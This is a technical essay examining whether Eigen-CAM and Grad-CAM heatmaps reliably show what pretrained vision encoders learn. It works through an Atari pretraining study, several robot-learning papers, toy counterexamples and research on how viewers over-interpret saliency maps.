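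Poor maps can also pass this test. Binder and colleagues show that maps of pure random noise do extremely well on it, because two samples of noise have almost nothing in common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. Eigen-CAM maps can also change for a meaningless reason, because the SVD may return the opposite sign for the randomised network. Ignoring the sign of the correlation only partly fixes this, because clipping has already removed different parts of the two maps.

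A second test by Adebayo and colleagues would be more demanding for Eigen-CAM. They shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Both networks are fully trained, but only the second has learned to connect images to their proper classes. If Eigen-CAM's maps looked the same for both encoders, a bright object in the map would be poor evidence that an encoder had learned to recognise it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues didn't include this test.

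## Judging pretrained encoders by their maps: the Atari study and robotics

Eigen-CAM seems best suited to comparing encoders that have no classifier, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) used it for this in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained encoders in many ways on Atari games, old console games often used to test game-playing programs, and examined the maps for signs of what each encoder had learned. They also published the encoders' scores in every game, so we can check the maps against how useful the encoders were.

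### The Atari Pre-training Benchmark

Earlier studies had compared encoders with different architectures and training data, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the training objective. Kim and colleagues kept both the same for their main encoders, which are all slightly modified ResNet-50s trained on the same 10 million transitions. A transition is one step of play, consisting of the screen, the player's action and the reward.

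The transitions come from recordings of DQN, a program that learned each game by trial and error. For each of 50 games, Kim and colleagues sampled 10,000 transitions from each of the first ten checkpoints of two training runs, so the data include both poor and competent play.

The training objectives differ in which parts of the recordings they use. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Training data | Example | What the encoder learns to do |
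|---|---|---|
| Images | CURL | Give similar features to two altered copies of the same screen |
| Video | ATC | Give features that match those of a screen shortly afterwards |
| Demonstrations (screens and actions) | BC | Predict the recorded action |
| Trajectories (screens, actions and rewards) | CQL-D | Estimate the future reward of each action |

BC stands for behaviour cloning, which means learning to imitate recorded actions.

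After pretraining, Kim and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a new head for each game. They used the 50 original games, ten new games of the same genres, and five new games with quite different tasks, such as arithmetic and Othello. In one set of experiments, the head learned to imitate an expert from 50,000 recorded frames. In another, it learned by reinforcement learning, playing the game for 50,000 steps and adjusting to the rewards. As a baseline, they trained heads on a frozen encoder with random weights.

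The next table shows average scores with imitation-trained heads. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a well-trained reference program. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Encoder | Original games | Similar games | Very different games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| CURL | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| ATC | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| BC | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
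| CQL-D | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that learning about objects and movement helps everywhere, while learning about actions and rewards helps mainly in games that resemble the training data. They base this conclusion on the scores and use the Eigen-CAM maps as additional support.

### The Eigen-CAM maps

For the fuller of two analyses, Kim and colleagues randomly picked one screen from each of two original games, Space Invaders and Boxing, and two similar games, Assault and Pong. They report that encoders trained only on images had difficulty capturing the objects that matter for the task, while those trained on video, demonstrations or trajectories identified them.

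In their main text, Kim and colleagues compared maps for Space Invaders, Assault and Surround, one of the very different games. In Space Invaders, the BC and CQL-D maps concentrated on the player's character, but the ATC map did not. The researchers saw the same pattern in Assault, which none of the encoders had trained on, and took this as supporting the idea that knowledge of the task carries over to games that look different.

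Kim and colleagues picked screens at random, which kept them from choosing the most flattering ones. But a single screen per game doesn't show how much a map changes from one moment to the next, and they judged the maps by eye, without a measure such as lift. Their two accounts of ATC also differ in emphasis. In the main text they contrast it with the encoders that concentrate on the player, but in the appendix they group it with the encoders that identify the important objects. Both accounts could be true if ATC's map is bright over several objects, but without a measurement it is hard to say which encoder's map is better.

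The Atari study doesn't describe a map from the random encoder, which would have been the most useful comparison. Space Invaders consists of small bright shapes on a black background, and even untrained filters respond differently to a shape than to plain black. A random encoder's map might therefore be bright over the player too. Without that map, we can't tell how much of the bright spot in BC's map comes from training.

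The player's position is another possible explanation, because the player's character moves along the bottom of the screen in both Space Invaders and Assault. If BC's features differed mainly between the bottom and the rest of the screen, its maps would be bright at the bottom in both games, whether or not the encoder recognised the character. Kim and colleagues note that players are in different places in Surround. Moving the character to another part of the screen and computing the map again would help separate the two explanations.

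The sign of the first component could also matter, and Kim and colleagues don't say how they handled it. The player's character is small, so a map with the wrong sign would usually leave it dark, as if the encoder had missed it. With one map per encoder and game, one wrong sign could make a good encoder look bad.

### The maps beside the scores

The table shows the scores with imitation-trained heads in the five games whose maps Kim and colleagues discuss. Each score is an average over three training runs. Kim and colleagues don't report the spread for individual games, so small differences may be due to chance.

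| Game | Random | CURL | ATC | BC | CQL-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 414.6 | 396.8 | 623.0 | 758.5 | 702.7 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −20.6 | −6.9 | −0.9 | −4.7 |
| Boxing | 9.5 | 54.7 | 59.4 | 32.3 | 45.3 |
| Space Invaders | 190.8 | 198.4 | 179.4 | 266.0 | 263.8 |
| Surround | −10.00 | −9.28 | −9.05 | −9.11 | −9.02 |

In Assault and Pong, the scores fit the maps well. Image-only CURL did about as badly as the random encoder, ATC did much better, and BC did better still.

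However, BC scored higher than CURL in 48 of the 60 original and similar games, lower in 11, and the same in one. Always predicting that BC would win, without looking at a heatmap, would have been right in three of the four games in the appendix. The maps would have led to the same prediction in all four, so here they add no information beyond the average scores.

Judging by the maps leads to a mistake in Boxing, where CURL scored 54.7, 70% of the way from random play to DQN's score, while BC reached only 41%. CURL also beat BC in Boxing when Kim and colleagues repeated the pretraining with weaker and with stronger recorded play (44.1 against 39.9, and 45.9 against 27.6), so chance is an unlikely explanation. CURL's lead over CQL-D is less reliable, because it disappeared in both repeats. MAE, the other image-only encoder, scored just 14.9 in Boxing, as the maps would suggest. CURL's features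 may well contain information about the boxers even though its map doesn't highlight them.

The scores in Space Invaders are harder to interpret. BC beat CURL, but ATC scored below both CURL and the random encoder, even though the appendix lists ATC among the encoders that identify important objects. All these scores are low, so the order of the encoders may mean little. The best pretrained encoder reached 296.2, only 9% of the way from random play to DQN's score of 1,794.2.

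The Assault results are a stronger objection, because they depend on how the head was trained. With reinforcement learning instead of imitation, the random encoder scored 607.7, higher than any pretrained encoder, and BC scored only 371.4. The encoder is frozen in both experiments, so its Eigen-CAM map for a given screen is the same. BC therefore had the same map, bright over the player, when it got one of its best results relative to the other encoders with imitation and one of its worst with reinforcement learning.

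This is an extreme case. Over all the similar games, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between scores from the two kinds of training, and in Pong, BC did best of the five encoders in the table under both kinds of training. But a map of a frozen encoder can't predict differences that come from how the head learns.

### Scores in very different games

In the five very different games, ATC averages 0.54 and BC 0.44, although BC's maps in Space Invaders and Assault are brighter over the player than ATC's. Kim and colleagues explain that knowing where the player is and what the enemies do helps only when the new game has a similar task. Brightness over the player is therefore a poor general criterion for choosing an encoder, even if the maps are accurate.

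Surround only weakly supports this explanation. Kim and colleagues write that task-specific knowledge is ineffective there, but CQL-D scored slightly higher than ATC, and BC was only 0.06 points behind. The best pretrained encoder in Surround, which scored −8.76, had learned to identify the action taken between two screens, so it too learned from demonstrations.

About three quarters of ATC's lead over BC comes from a different game, Human Cannonball, in which the player fires a projectile against gravity. The reported averages for both encoders equal the mean over Human Cannonball, Basic Math and Surround, after trimming the extremes. Kim and colleagues do not discuss a map for Human Cannonball.

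Training the heads with reinforcement learning again changes the order. CURL, whose maps supposedly missed the important objects, averaged 0.14 in the very different games, ahead of ATC at 0.08 and BC at 0.07.

### A screen of 36 cells

The Atari encoders take screens of 84×84 pixels and produce a feature map of 6×6 locations. An unmodified ResNet-50 would reduce such a small screen to 3×3, so Kim and colleagues' version is already finer than usual. Still, each cell of the heatmap covers

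$$\frac{84}{6} = 14$$

pixels in each direction, or 196 pixels in total, assuming that they used the last layer, as is normal for Eigen-CAM.

Kim and colleagues report that objects in these games range from a few hundred pixels down to one or two. A two-pixel ball fills about 1% of a cell, and even a 400-pixel object covers only about two cells. As a rule of thumb, a target should cover four cells, or 784 pixels (28×28), for the map's peak to fall inside it reliably.

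A map this coarse can be bright near the player's character, but it often can't separate the character from whatever is next to it. In Space Invaders, a character that has just fired may share a cell with its shot. Smoothly enlarging the map then turns that cell into a round spot that seems to mark a particular object.

A second complication is that each input to the encoder is a stack of four consecutive greyscale frames, which lets it detect movement. The first layer combines the four frames, and Eigen-CAM produces one score per cell for the whole stack. Drawing the map over a single frame therefore leaves out three of the frames that the scores are based on.

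If a ball moves five pixels per frame, it travels 15 pixels between the first frame and the fourth, slightly more than the width of a cell. A bright cell could mark where the ball was, where it is now, or the change between the frames. This matters particularly for ATC, which learned to match a screen with one three steps later. Its features may respond to movement that isn't visible in the picture under the heatmap.

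Kim and colleagues also studied small objects without using heatmaps. They divided the 60 original and similar games into 20 with small objects, 30 with medium ones and ten with large ones. Then they compared CURL and ATC with encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of the feature map. The latter did relatively badly in games with small objects and relatively well in those with large ones. A small object can disappear completely when training hides part of the input, which would explain the result. The grouping is rough, and object size may correlate with other differences between the games, but the comparison covers 60 games and doesn't depend on locating a two-pixel ball within a 14-pixel heatmap cell.

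### Heatmaps in robot learning

Grad-CAM needs the gradient of a network's output. Robot researchers can often compute it because they train a policy, a network that turns camera images into movements. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 therefore use Grad-CAM or a closely related method to show which parts of an image matter for a robot's movements.

*FEWT* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a two-armed robot on wheels from human demonstrations. It uses Grad-CAM as "an auxiliary tool" to check where the robot's visual encoder focuses. To test whether parts of the design help, it uses ablation experiments, which remove a part and measure the robot's success again.

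*PointMapPolicy* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a variant, Grad-CAM++, to a policy that takes colour images and point maps, which give each pixel's position in space. The heatmaps are meant to show which regions of each input influence the robot's actions.

This policy has no single obvious output to explain. It generates a sequence of actions by removing random noise in four steps. Computing a gradient therefore requires choosing a denoising step, an action in the sequence and one or more of the numbers that describe that action. A different choice, or different starting noise, can change the map.

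Removing an input gives clearer evidence of what the policy uses. On CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot tries to follow five instructions in a row, Jia and colleagues' full policy completed 4.01 instructions on average. A version with only colour images completed 3.15, and one with only point maps completed 2.03. Many CALVIN instructions name a colour, such as "red block", so the large loss without colour makes sense.

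### Action error as a target

*DynaFLIP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a more specific target for Grad-CAM. The DynaFLIP encoder started as DINOv2 and then learned from 260,000 clips of people and robots handling objects. Its training matched changes in the images with text descriptions and with the 3D movement of points. Lee and colleagues compared it with six other encoders, including the original DINOv2. They froze each encoder and trained a small three-layer policy on its features.

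An action consists of several numbers, such as how far to move in each direction and how much to close the gripper. Write $b_d$ for the numbers in the demonstrator's action and $\hat b_d$ for the policy's predictions. The target is the negative mean squared error over all $D$ numbers:

$$y = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}(\hat b_d - b_d)^2.$$

The target rises towards zero as the prediction gets closer to the demonstration. Grad-CAM then computes the gradient of $y$ with respect to the features, as it would for a class score.

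Lee and colleagues say that the resulting map highlights the regions that "most strongly support accurate action prediction". The gradient suggests a narrower reading:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{2}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}(b_d-\hat b_d)\,\frac{\partial \hat b_d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Each number's effect on the map is multiplied by its remaining error, so a perfectly predicted number contributes nothing, even if the policy relied heavily on the image to predict it.

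Suppose a robot is about to grasp a cup. The policy uses the cup's position to predict the correct sideways movement, but it closes the gripper by 0.2 when the demonstrator closed it by 1.0. The sideways movement has zero error, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, and the map depends only on what affects the gripper prediction. If that prediction depends on the robot's hand and not on the cup, the cup will be dark on the map, even though the policy used it to aim.

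The direction of the error also affects the map. If the policy closes the gripper by 0.9, which is too little, features that increase the prediction get positive weights. If it closes the gripper by 1.1, which is too much, the same features get negative weights. Grad-CAM removes negative values from the final map, so two almost identical predictions can give maps that highlight different regions. Using the predicted number as the target would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to choose how to combine several numbers into one.

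Lee and colleagues' map is best read as showing where stronger features would reduce the policy's remaining error. It can change with the policy, the demonstrator's action, and how well the policy has learned that movement. Eigen-CAM instead shows which regions stand out along the strongest direction in the image's features. It needs no policy or demonstration, so retraining the policy on a frozen encoder doesn't change its map.

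Kim and colleagues trained a head for every game, so they could also have used an action-based target. In Assault, a Grad-CAM map for the chosen action might have differed between the head trained by imitation and the one trained by reinforcement learning. That difference might have helped explain why BC did well with one head and badly with the other.

Lee and colleagues report that DynaFLIP's maps concentrate on the objects the robot handles, while the other encoders' maps spread over the background or irrelevant objects. Part of this visible difference comes from grid resolution. Two of the other encoders, R3M and LIV, are ResNets with a final grid of 7×7. DynaFLIP divides the same 224×224 image into a 16×16 grid of patches, so its maps can be much more sharply concentrated. DINOv2 is the fairer comparison because it has the same grid as DynaFLIP.

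Lee and colleagues also coloured each image by the first three principal components of its features. These pictures are much closer to Eigen-CAM because they don't involve the policy. DynaFLIP's colours followed whole objects more consistently than the other encoders' did. Having both kinds of picture is useful because an encoder may separate an object clearly from its surroundings while the policy makes little use of it.

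### A different target for each encoder

Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared four encoders on a simulated task in which a robot places a square nut on a peg. Their own method, VRP, trains the encoder together with a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The four encoders had learned different things, so Hung and colleagues gave each its own Grad-CAM target:

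| Encoder | Grad-CAM target |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | Predicted action |
| Trained to place nearby video frames close together | Distance to the features of the goal |
| DINOv2 | Output of a probe that predicts the object's pose |
| VRP | Critic's estimate for the action |

Each target suits its encoder, but comparing the maps mixes the effects of the encoders with those of the targets. DINOv2's map, for example, spread over every object in the scene, but it might have looked quite different with a target based on actions.

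Hung and colleagues don't judge an encoder only by whether its map highlights the object. They note that the imitation-trained encoder's map does so, even though a linear probe could predict the object's orientation from that encoder's features only slightly better than from a random encoder's.

Hung and colleagues also found that some critics hardly used the images. A critic also receives readings of the robot's own position, which alone can reveal how far a successful demonstration has progressed. To measure how much a critic used each input, they took pairs of moments from the demonstrations and replaced one input with the same input from the other moment. They measured how far the critic's estimate moved towards its estimate for the other moment. A value of 1 means it moved all the way, and 0 means it didn't move.

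For a critic trained with SAC, a standard method, replacing the position readings gave 0.90 and replacing the image gave 0.09. For VRP's critic, the values were 0.35 and 0.53. An ordinary Grad-CAM map would not show this difference, because the software rescales every map to full brightness, even when the critic's output barely depends on the camera. Lee and colleagues' maps would not show such a difference either, since their policies also receive the robot's position.

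The camera images raise the same problem as the four frames in Atari. All the encoders except DINOv2 receive the pictures from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist as one stack, and combine them from the first layer on. Hung and colleagues draw the heatmaps over the fixed camera's picture, but if the maps come from the encoder's tokens, as is usual for transformers, a region may be bright because of something at the same position in the wrist camera's picture. DINOv2 avoids this by processing each camera's picture separately, but it has only 6×6 patches per picture, while the others have 9×9. Its map would therefore look more spread out even if it responded to the same objects.

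## From a bright object to a learned feature

Kim and colleagues saw maps that were bright over the player's character and took them as a sign that pretraining had taught those encoders to identify it. This inference has several steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The map is bright on the object.
2. So the main variation in the encoder's features lies there.
3. So the encoder represents the object.
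4. So it represents what the task needs to know about the object.
5. So a head trained on the features will use that information.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin base most of the inference from a bright object to a learned feature on the assumption that training preserves the relevant spatial features and smooths out the rest. If so, whatever dominates the last layer would be relevant, and the middle steps of the inference would follow. They don't test the assumption, and later experiments count against it.

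### What a bright region establishes

Anyone can check the first claim by looking at the map, if the object is large enough for the grid and the map has the right sign. The second claim follows from how Eigen-CAM works, if "main" is read carefully. In a centred map, a bright location has features far from the image's average along the direction of greatest variance. But that direction may account for little of the total variance. Centring leaves at most 48 independent directions among the 49 locations of ResNet-50's last layer, so the first is guaranteed to account for only 1/48 of the variance, or about 2%.

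Printing the share $\eta_1$ beside the map addresses that objection. A second objection is that the map describes variation within a single image. Across a whole game, the encoder's features may vary mostly along other directions, which a single map does not show.

### A player and an enemy

Suppose an encoder turns a game screen into a 3×3 grid with two channels. Channel 1 is 2 in the player's cell and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 is 1 in the enemy's cell and 0 elsewhere. After subtracting the channel averages, 0.22 and 0.11, the table of squared totals and overlaps is

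$$A_c^{\top}A_c = \begin{pmatrix} 3.56 & -0.22 \\ -0.22 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first direction is about (1.00, −0.08), which is almost exactly channel 1. It accounts for 80% of the variance (3.57 of 4.44). The player scores 1.78 along this direction, the enemy −0.29 and each background cell −0.21. Clipping sets the enemy and the background to zero, so the heatmap shows a bright player on an empty screen.

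The features nevertheless contain the enemy's exact position. A linear probe (a linear model that reads one quantity from frozen features) only has to copy channel 2 to find the enemy without error. A head that receives the whole grid can also compare the two positions. If $x_i$ is the column number of cell $i$, then

$$\sum_i x_i A_{i2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i A_{i1}$$

is the enemy's column minus the player's, which is what a head needs to aim or dodge. Someone who judged this encoder by its heatmap would conclude that it had missed the enemy.

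If we swap the strengths, so that the player's cell has a 1 and the enemy's a 2, the player vanishes instead. In the last row of the table, the player's cell is back to 2 and the enemy's is 4.

| Player's value | Enemy's value | Player's score | Enemy's score | Background score | Bright after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.78 | −0.29 | −0.21 | Player |
| 1 | 2 | −0.29 | 1.78 | −0.21 | Enemy |
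| 2 | 4 | −0.59 | 3.56 | −0.42 | Enemy |

A linear probe finds both characters perfectly in all three cases. The first component explains a high share of the variance but misses the enemy, which accounts for the remaining 20%. Looking at the second component helps. In the original example, the enemy scores 0.87 on it, the player 0.04 and the background −0.13. With thousands of channels, though, the enemy could be in the tenth component.

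### Bright without training, dark despite training

Whether an encoder "represents" an object depends on what the word means. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) adopt a practical criterion from work on neuroscience. A pattern of activity counts as a representation if we can reliably decode the expected information from it, and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

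An Eigen-CAM map gives some support for the decoding half. If the features in the player's cell differ from those elsewhere, they contain some information about what is there, though perhaps very little. An encoder with one channel that responds to anything that isn't black would highlight the player in Space Invaders, but it would give the same features to an enemy of the same size and brightness, so no head could tell the two apart from their features alone.

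An object can be bright before the encoder has learned anything. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) added up all the channels of ResNet-50's last feature map and used the locations above the average to draw a box. The box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object's box on 51.9% of ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-trained weights, and on 48.2% with random weights. On a collection of bird photographs, the results were 44.8% and 41.8%, respectively.

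Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects, which makes ReLU more likely to set background features to zero as the signal passes through many layers. In line with this, untrained networks did worse when they had fewer stages or used a sigmoid or arctangent in place of ReLU. But softplus, a smooth function that never quite reaches zero, did at least as well as ReLU (51.0%), so exact zeros can't be essential.

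Their method is a plain sum of channels, so the result applies most directly to uncentred Eigen-CAM, which also sums channels with non-negative weights when the features are non-negative. For centred maps, the result is only a reason for caution. An untrained vision transformer fell further behind its trained version (40.5% against 50.9%), so there is more reason for caution with convolutional encoders such as those in the Atari study. The best response is to show the untrained encoder's map alongside the trained one and credit training only with the difference.

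The opposite mistake is to conclude that the encoder has no information about an object because the object is dark in the heatmap. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

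In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than half of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, a network could still identify the easy property perfectly, but it needed at least four components to identify the hard one better than chance.

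The hard property accounted for only a small share of the variance, but the networks did use that share. Shifting the features along the hard property's direction reversed a network's answers about that property and left its answers about the easy one unchanged.

These components describe variation across many inputs, while Eigen-CAM's component describes variation across the locations of one image, so the percentages don't apply to Eigen-CAM. But the experiment contradicts the assumption that training gives relevant features the most variance. The two properties were equally necessary for the networks' task, yet their shares of the variance differed by a factor of ten.

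### Location versus content

Suppose the map is bright on the ball in Pong and the encoder has learned to detect balls. Playing the game also requires knowing which way the ball is moving. A short proof shows that the map can't reveal whether the encoder has that information.

Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates channel space (and may reflect it) without changing any length or angle, so that $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity. Rotating every feature vector turns $A$ into $AQ$. Substituting the SVD of $A$ gives

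$$AQ = U\Sigma V^{\top}Q = U\Sigma (Q^{\top}V)^{\top}.$$

This is a valid SVD of the rotated features. $U$ and $\Sigma$ are the same as before, and the first direction is now $Q^{\top}v_1$. The new map is therefore

$$(AQ)(Q^{\top}v_1) = A\,QQ^{\top}v_1 = Av_1,$$

which is the old map, apart from the usual arbitrary sign. Centring makes no difference, because subtracting the averages before or after the rotation gives the same result.

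The map depends only on the dot products between locations, $AA^{\top}$, which stay the same when the channel space is rotated. It therefore shows how features at different locations relate to one another, but not their direction in channel space, which can encode their content.

Rotating an encoder's features the same way for every image loses no information, since a linear head can rotate them back. Such rotations don't affect Eigen-CAM maps, which is helpful when comparing training runs. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that an orthogonal transformation explains most of the difference between networks trained separately on the same data. Two runs may therefore store the same information in different channels and still produce similar maps.

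However, Eigen-CAM processes each image separately, so the rotation can also differ between images and carry information. Suppose one encoder outputs (5, 0) in the ball's cell when the ball moves left and (0, 5) when it moves right, with zeros everywhere else. A second encoder outputs (5, 0) in both cases. On a 3×3 grid, all four heatmaps are identical, with 4.44 in the ball's cell and −0.56 in every other cell, but a head can recover the direction only from the first encoder's output.

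Eigen-CAM maps can fail to show colour information in the same way. A robot that has to pick up a block only if it is red needs an encoder that distinguishes red from blue. If colour changes only the direction of the block's features and not their length, the encoder can give the same maps as one that ignores colour.

It is also hard to guess which property of an object dominates the learned features. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in a picture. Colour accounted for the most variance in the final pooling layer of plain convolutional networks, but in ResNets shape did, even though colour was the easiest property to learn. When the pictures contained three objects and the networks also had to compare them, colour and texture were more dominant than shape in both types of network.

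Examining more components may not be enough to find a property missing from the map. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built 28 edge filters that differed in the frequency, angle and phase of the edges they responded to, then tried to recover those three properties from the filters' responses. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, even with six components. A related method that doesn't require components to be at right angles recovered all three. The researchers judged success by eye, but they knew what to look for, and users of Eigen-CAM usually don't.

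### Rescaling a channel

Rotating the features can change their content without affecting the map, and rescaling them can change the map even when the same content can still be read from them.

Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that multiplies each channel by its own non-zero factor. If a linear head computes $Aw$ from the original features, it can compute exactly the same output from the rescaled features by dividing each weight by the matching factor:

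$$(AD)(D^{-1}w) = Aw.$$

In the player–enemy table, multiplying channel 2 by 4 turns the first row into the last and moves the bright spot from the player to the enemy. A probe for the enemy gives identical output in both rows, with a weight of 1 in the first and 0.25 in the last. Two encoders with the same linearly readable information can therefore have maps that highlight different objects. Real encoders can easily differ in this way, because their normalisation layers have a learned scale for each channel.

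More general transformations can change the map further. ResNet-50's last layer has 49 locations and 2,048 channels. If the 49 feature vectors are linearly independent, an invertible transformation of the channels can turn them into any other set of 49 linearly independent vectors. For a single photograph, we could choose a transformation that makes the centred map show an unrelated shape, such as a cross, and a linear head could still undo the transformation exactly.

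Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) give a good reply to this argument in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They accept that a following layer can undo any invertible transformation, but they deny that the scale of features is irrelevant. Gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance, so rescaling a head's input can change the solution it reaches in a limited training time. They also found that networks with the same architecture develop similar large principal components from different random starting points, so scale is a reproducible result of training.

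In the player–enemy example, the two directions have squared singular values of 3.57 and 0.87. When a linear probe trains by gradient descent with small steps, its error along each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to that direction's value, so it would learn about the player roughly four times as fast as about the enemy. The bright object therefore has an advantage only in speed, and a probe that solves directly for the best weights learns about both at once.

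*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes both positions. For judging frozen encoders, the choice depends on how the head will be trained. Scale matters more if the head will train briefly on little data, and less if it can train until its error stops falling.

### Will a head use it?

Even if an object is bright in the heatmap and its features contain everything the task needs, a head might still ignore them. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested heatmaps on a network they had built to ignore part of the image. They trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet but fixed all the head's weights at zero for the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature map. As a result, the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image's area, could not influence the prediction.

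They made 200 images with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in this dead strip. To measure brightness in the strip, they took the square root of the sum of the map's squared values there and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The table shows the averages, multiplied by 100, for three of their eight methods.

| Method | Photographs joined together | Generated images |
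|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eigen-CAM had the highest score of all eight. A uniform map would score 49, so Eigen-CAM's maps were about as bright in the dead strip as anywhere else. This brightness reasonably describes the encoder, whose filters respond to both animals, but it isn't evidence that the head uses the lower animal.

The best evidence for the last step of the inference comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who trained new classifiers on their networks' features to predict a label that was related equally strongly to the easy and the hard property. When both properties were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one, which had more variance, but they relied on the two about equally when both were only weakly predictive.

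A head may therefore rely on the bright object when several cues would work equally well. In a game where both the player's and the enemy's positions matter, neither can replace the other, so learning the weaker cue too should help the head. The way the head learns also matters, since one frozen Atari encoder gave opposite results in Assault when heads were trained differently.

### When the information is somewhere else

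The inference also assumes that information about an object is stored at the object's location. It may be stored elsewhere, because each location's features depend on a wide area of the image. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network, for example, the head receives only the top five rows of the feature map, which correspond to the top 80 rows of pixels. Pixels as far down as row 170 can still affect the prediction, because the features in those five rows also depend on pixels below row 80.

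That network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the zeros. ImageNet objects tend to be near the centre, so much of the useful information probably reached the head through cells above the object. In a game, an encoder could similarly store "enemy close on the right" in the player's cell. The enemy might then be dark on the map even though a head could easily choose actions that avoid it.

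A large moving background causes a different problem. If half the screen scrolls in the 6×6 grid of the Atari encoders, one channel might be 1 in the 18 scrolling cells and another might be 2 in the player's cell, in the still half. The player's response is twice as strong, but the background covers 18 times the area, so the first component mainly separates the two halves of the screen. Scrolling cells score 0.50, the player's cell scores −0.85 and the other still cells score −0.48.

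With this sign, clipping removes the player and leaves half the screen bright. With the opposite sign, the player is the brightest cell, but the rest of the still half is 56% as bright. The player doesn't stand out clearly in either map, although a probe could find it perfectly from the second channel. Training on actions might teach an encoder to suppress the scrolling. But Lampinen and colleagues found that common and easily learned features tend to take up more variance, and a scrolling background is probably both.

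Sometimes the background is the cue. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, mention a claim that an agent in a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour and prepared for the next race. If the colour adds the same vector to the features at every location, centring removes that vector and the map is the same at noon and at dusk. A head that averages the features over the image could still easily detect the difference.

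A cue may also be in the background. Somani and Prasad point out in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that a bird classifier may rely on a perch or foliage that tends to appear with a certain species. In that case, an Eigen-CAM map that was bright on the bird would look reassuring and hide the classifier's reliance on the background.

### How viewers read plausible maps

People supply much of a heatmap's meaning. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers on game-playing and similar agents and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated bright areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional experimental evidence.

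Some of the claims would be hard to refute with any experiment. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues suggest that researchers understand the games in terms of concepts such as a ball, a paddle and an enemy, and assume that the bright regions correspond to the same concepts inside the network.

Atrey and colleagues tested three such readings by changing the state of the game and recomputing the maps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A gap in the wall was bright on the map, which fitted a popular idea that agents learn to aim at such "tunnels". But when they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the pattern, the brightness didn't consistently follow the gap and depended heavily on where the gap was on the screen.

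In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. Changing the displayed score made the agent play worse, so it was probably using those pixels somehow. But some changes did much more harm than others while the brightness of the score stayed nearly the same, so the map couldn't show which changes would matter.

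The third reading was that enemies near the player were brighter, as if the agent were watching for danger. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and brightness were weakly correlated in the expected direction for two of the five enemies (−0.30 and −0.28), while the other three correlations were close to zero or slightly positive. When the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero, so the pattern viewers had seen was at best a weak coincidence.

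This study examined published claims and a few readings that the researchers chose. It didn't measure how a group of people interpret heatmaps. The maps came from methods that explain an agent's output. Eigen-CAM maps don't involve an output, so their users have even less reason to infer behaviour from them.

The same danger exists for principal components. Dey and colleagues call their own interpretations subjective and warn that people are more likely to notice a change they already expect. They published their interpretations so that others could disagree. Comparing several heatmap methods is another safeguard, because a single map might look convincing on its own. Somani and Prasad found that the maps from two popular methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, often overlapped by less than 40% on the same photographs.

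### A cheap source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend heatmaps for exploration, to find hypotheses that an experiment can then test. They propose stating each hypothesis in three parts: what is bright, what the network has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result. For the Atari encoders, a hypothesis might be that the player is bright because the encoder has learned to distinguish the player from other characters, and that a head trained on the encoder will therefore do better in games that depend on the player's position. Each part can be wrong separately.

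Eigen-CAM suits this use well because its maps take little compute and need no head. A researcher with ten encoders could compute maps for a hundred screens in minutes and notice that one encoder's maps keep highlighting the score display. If an idea based on that pattern proves wrong, the researcher has only run one unnecessary test.

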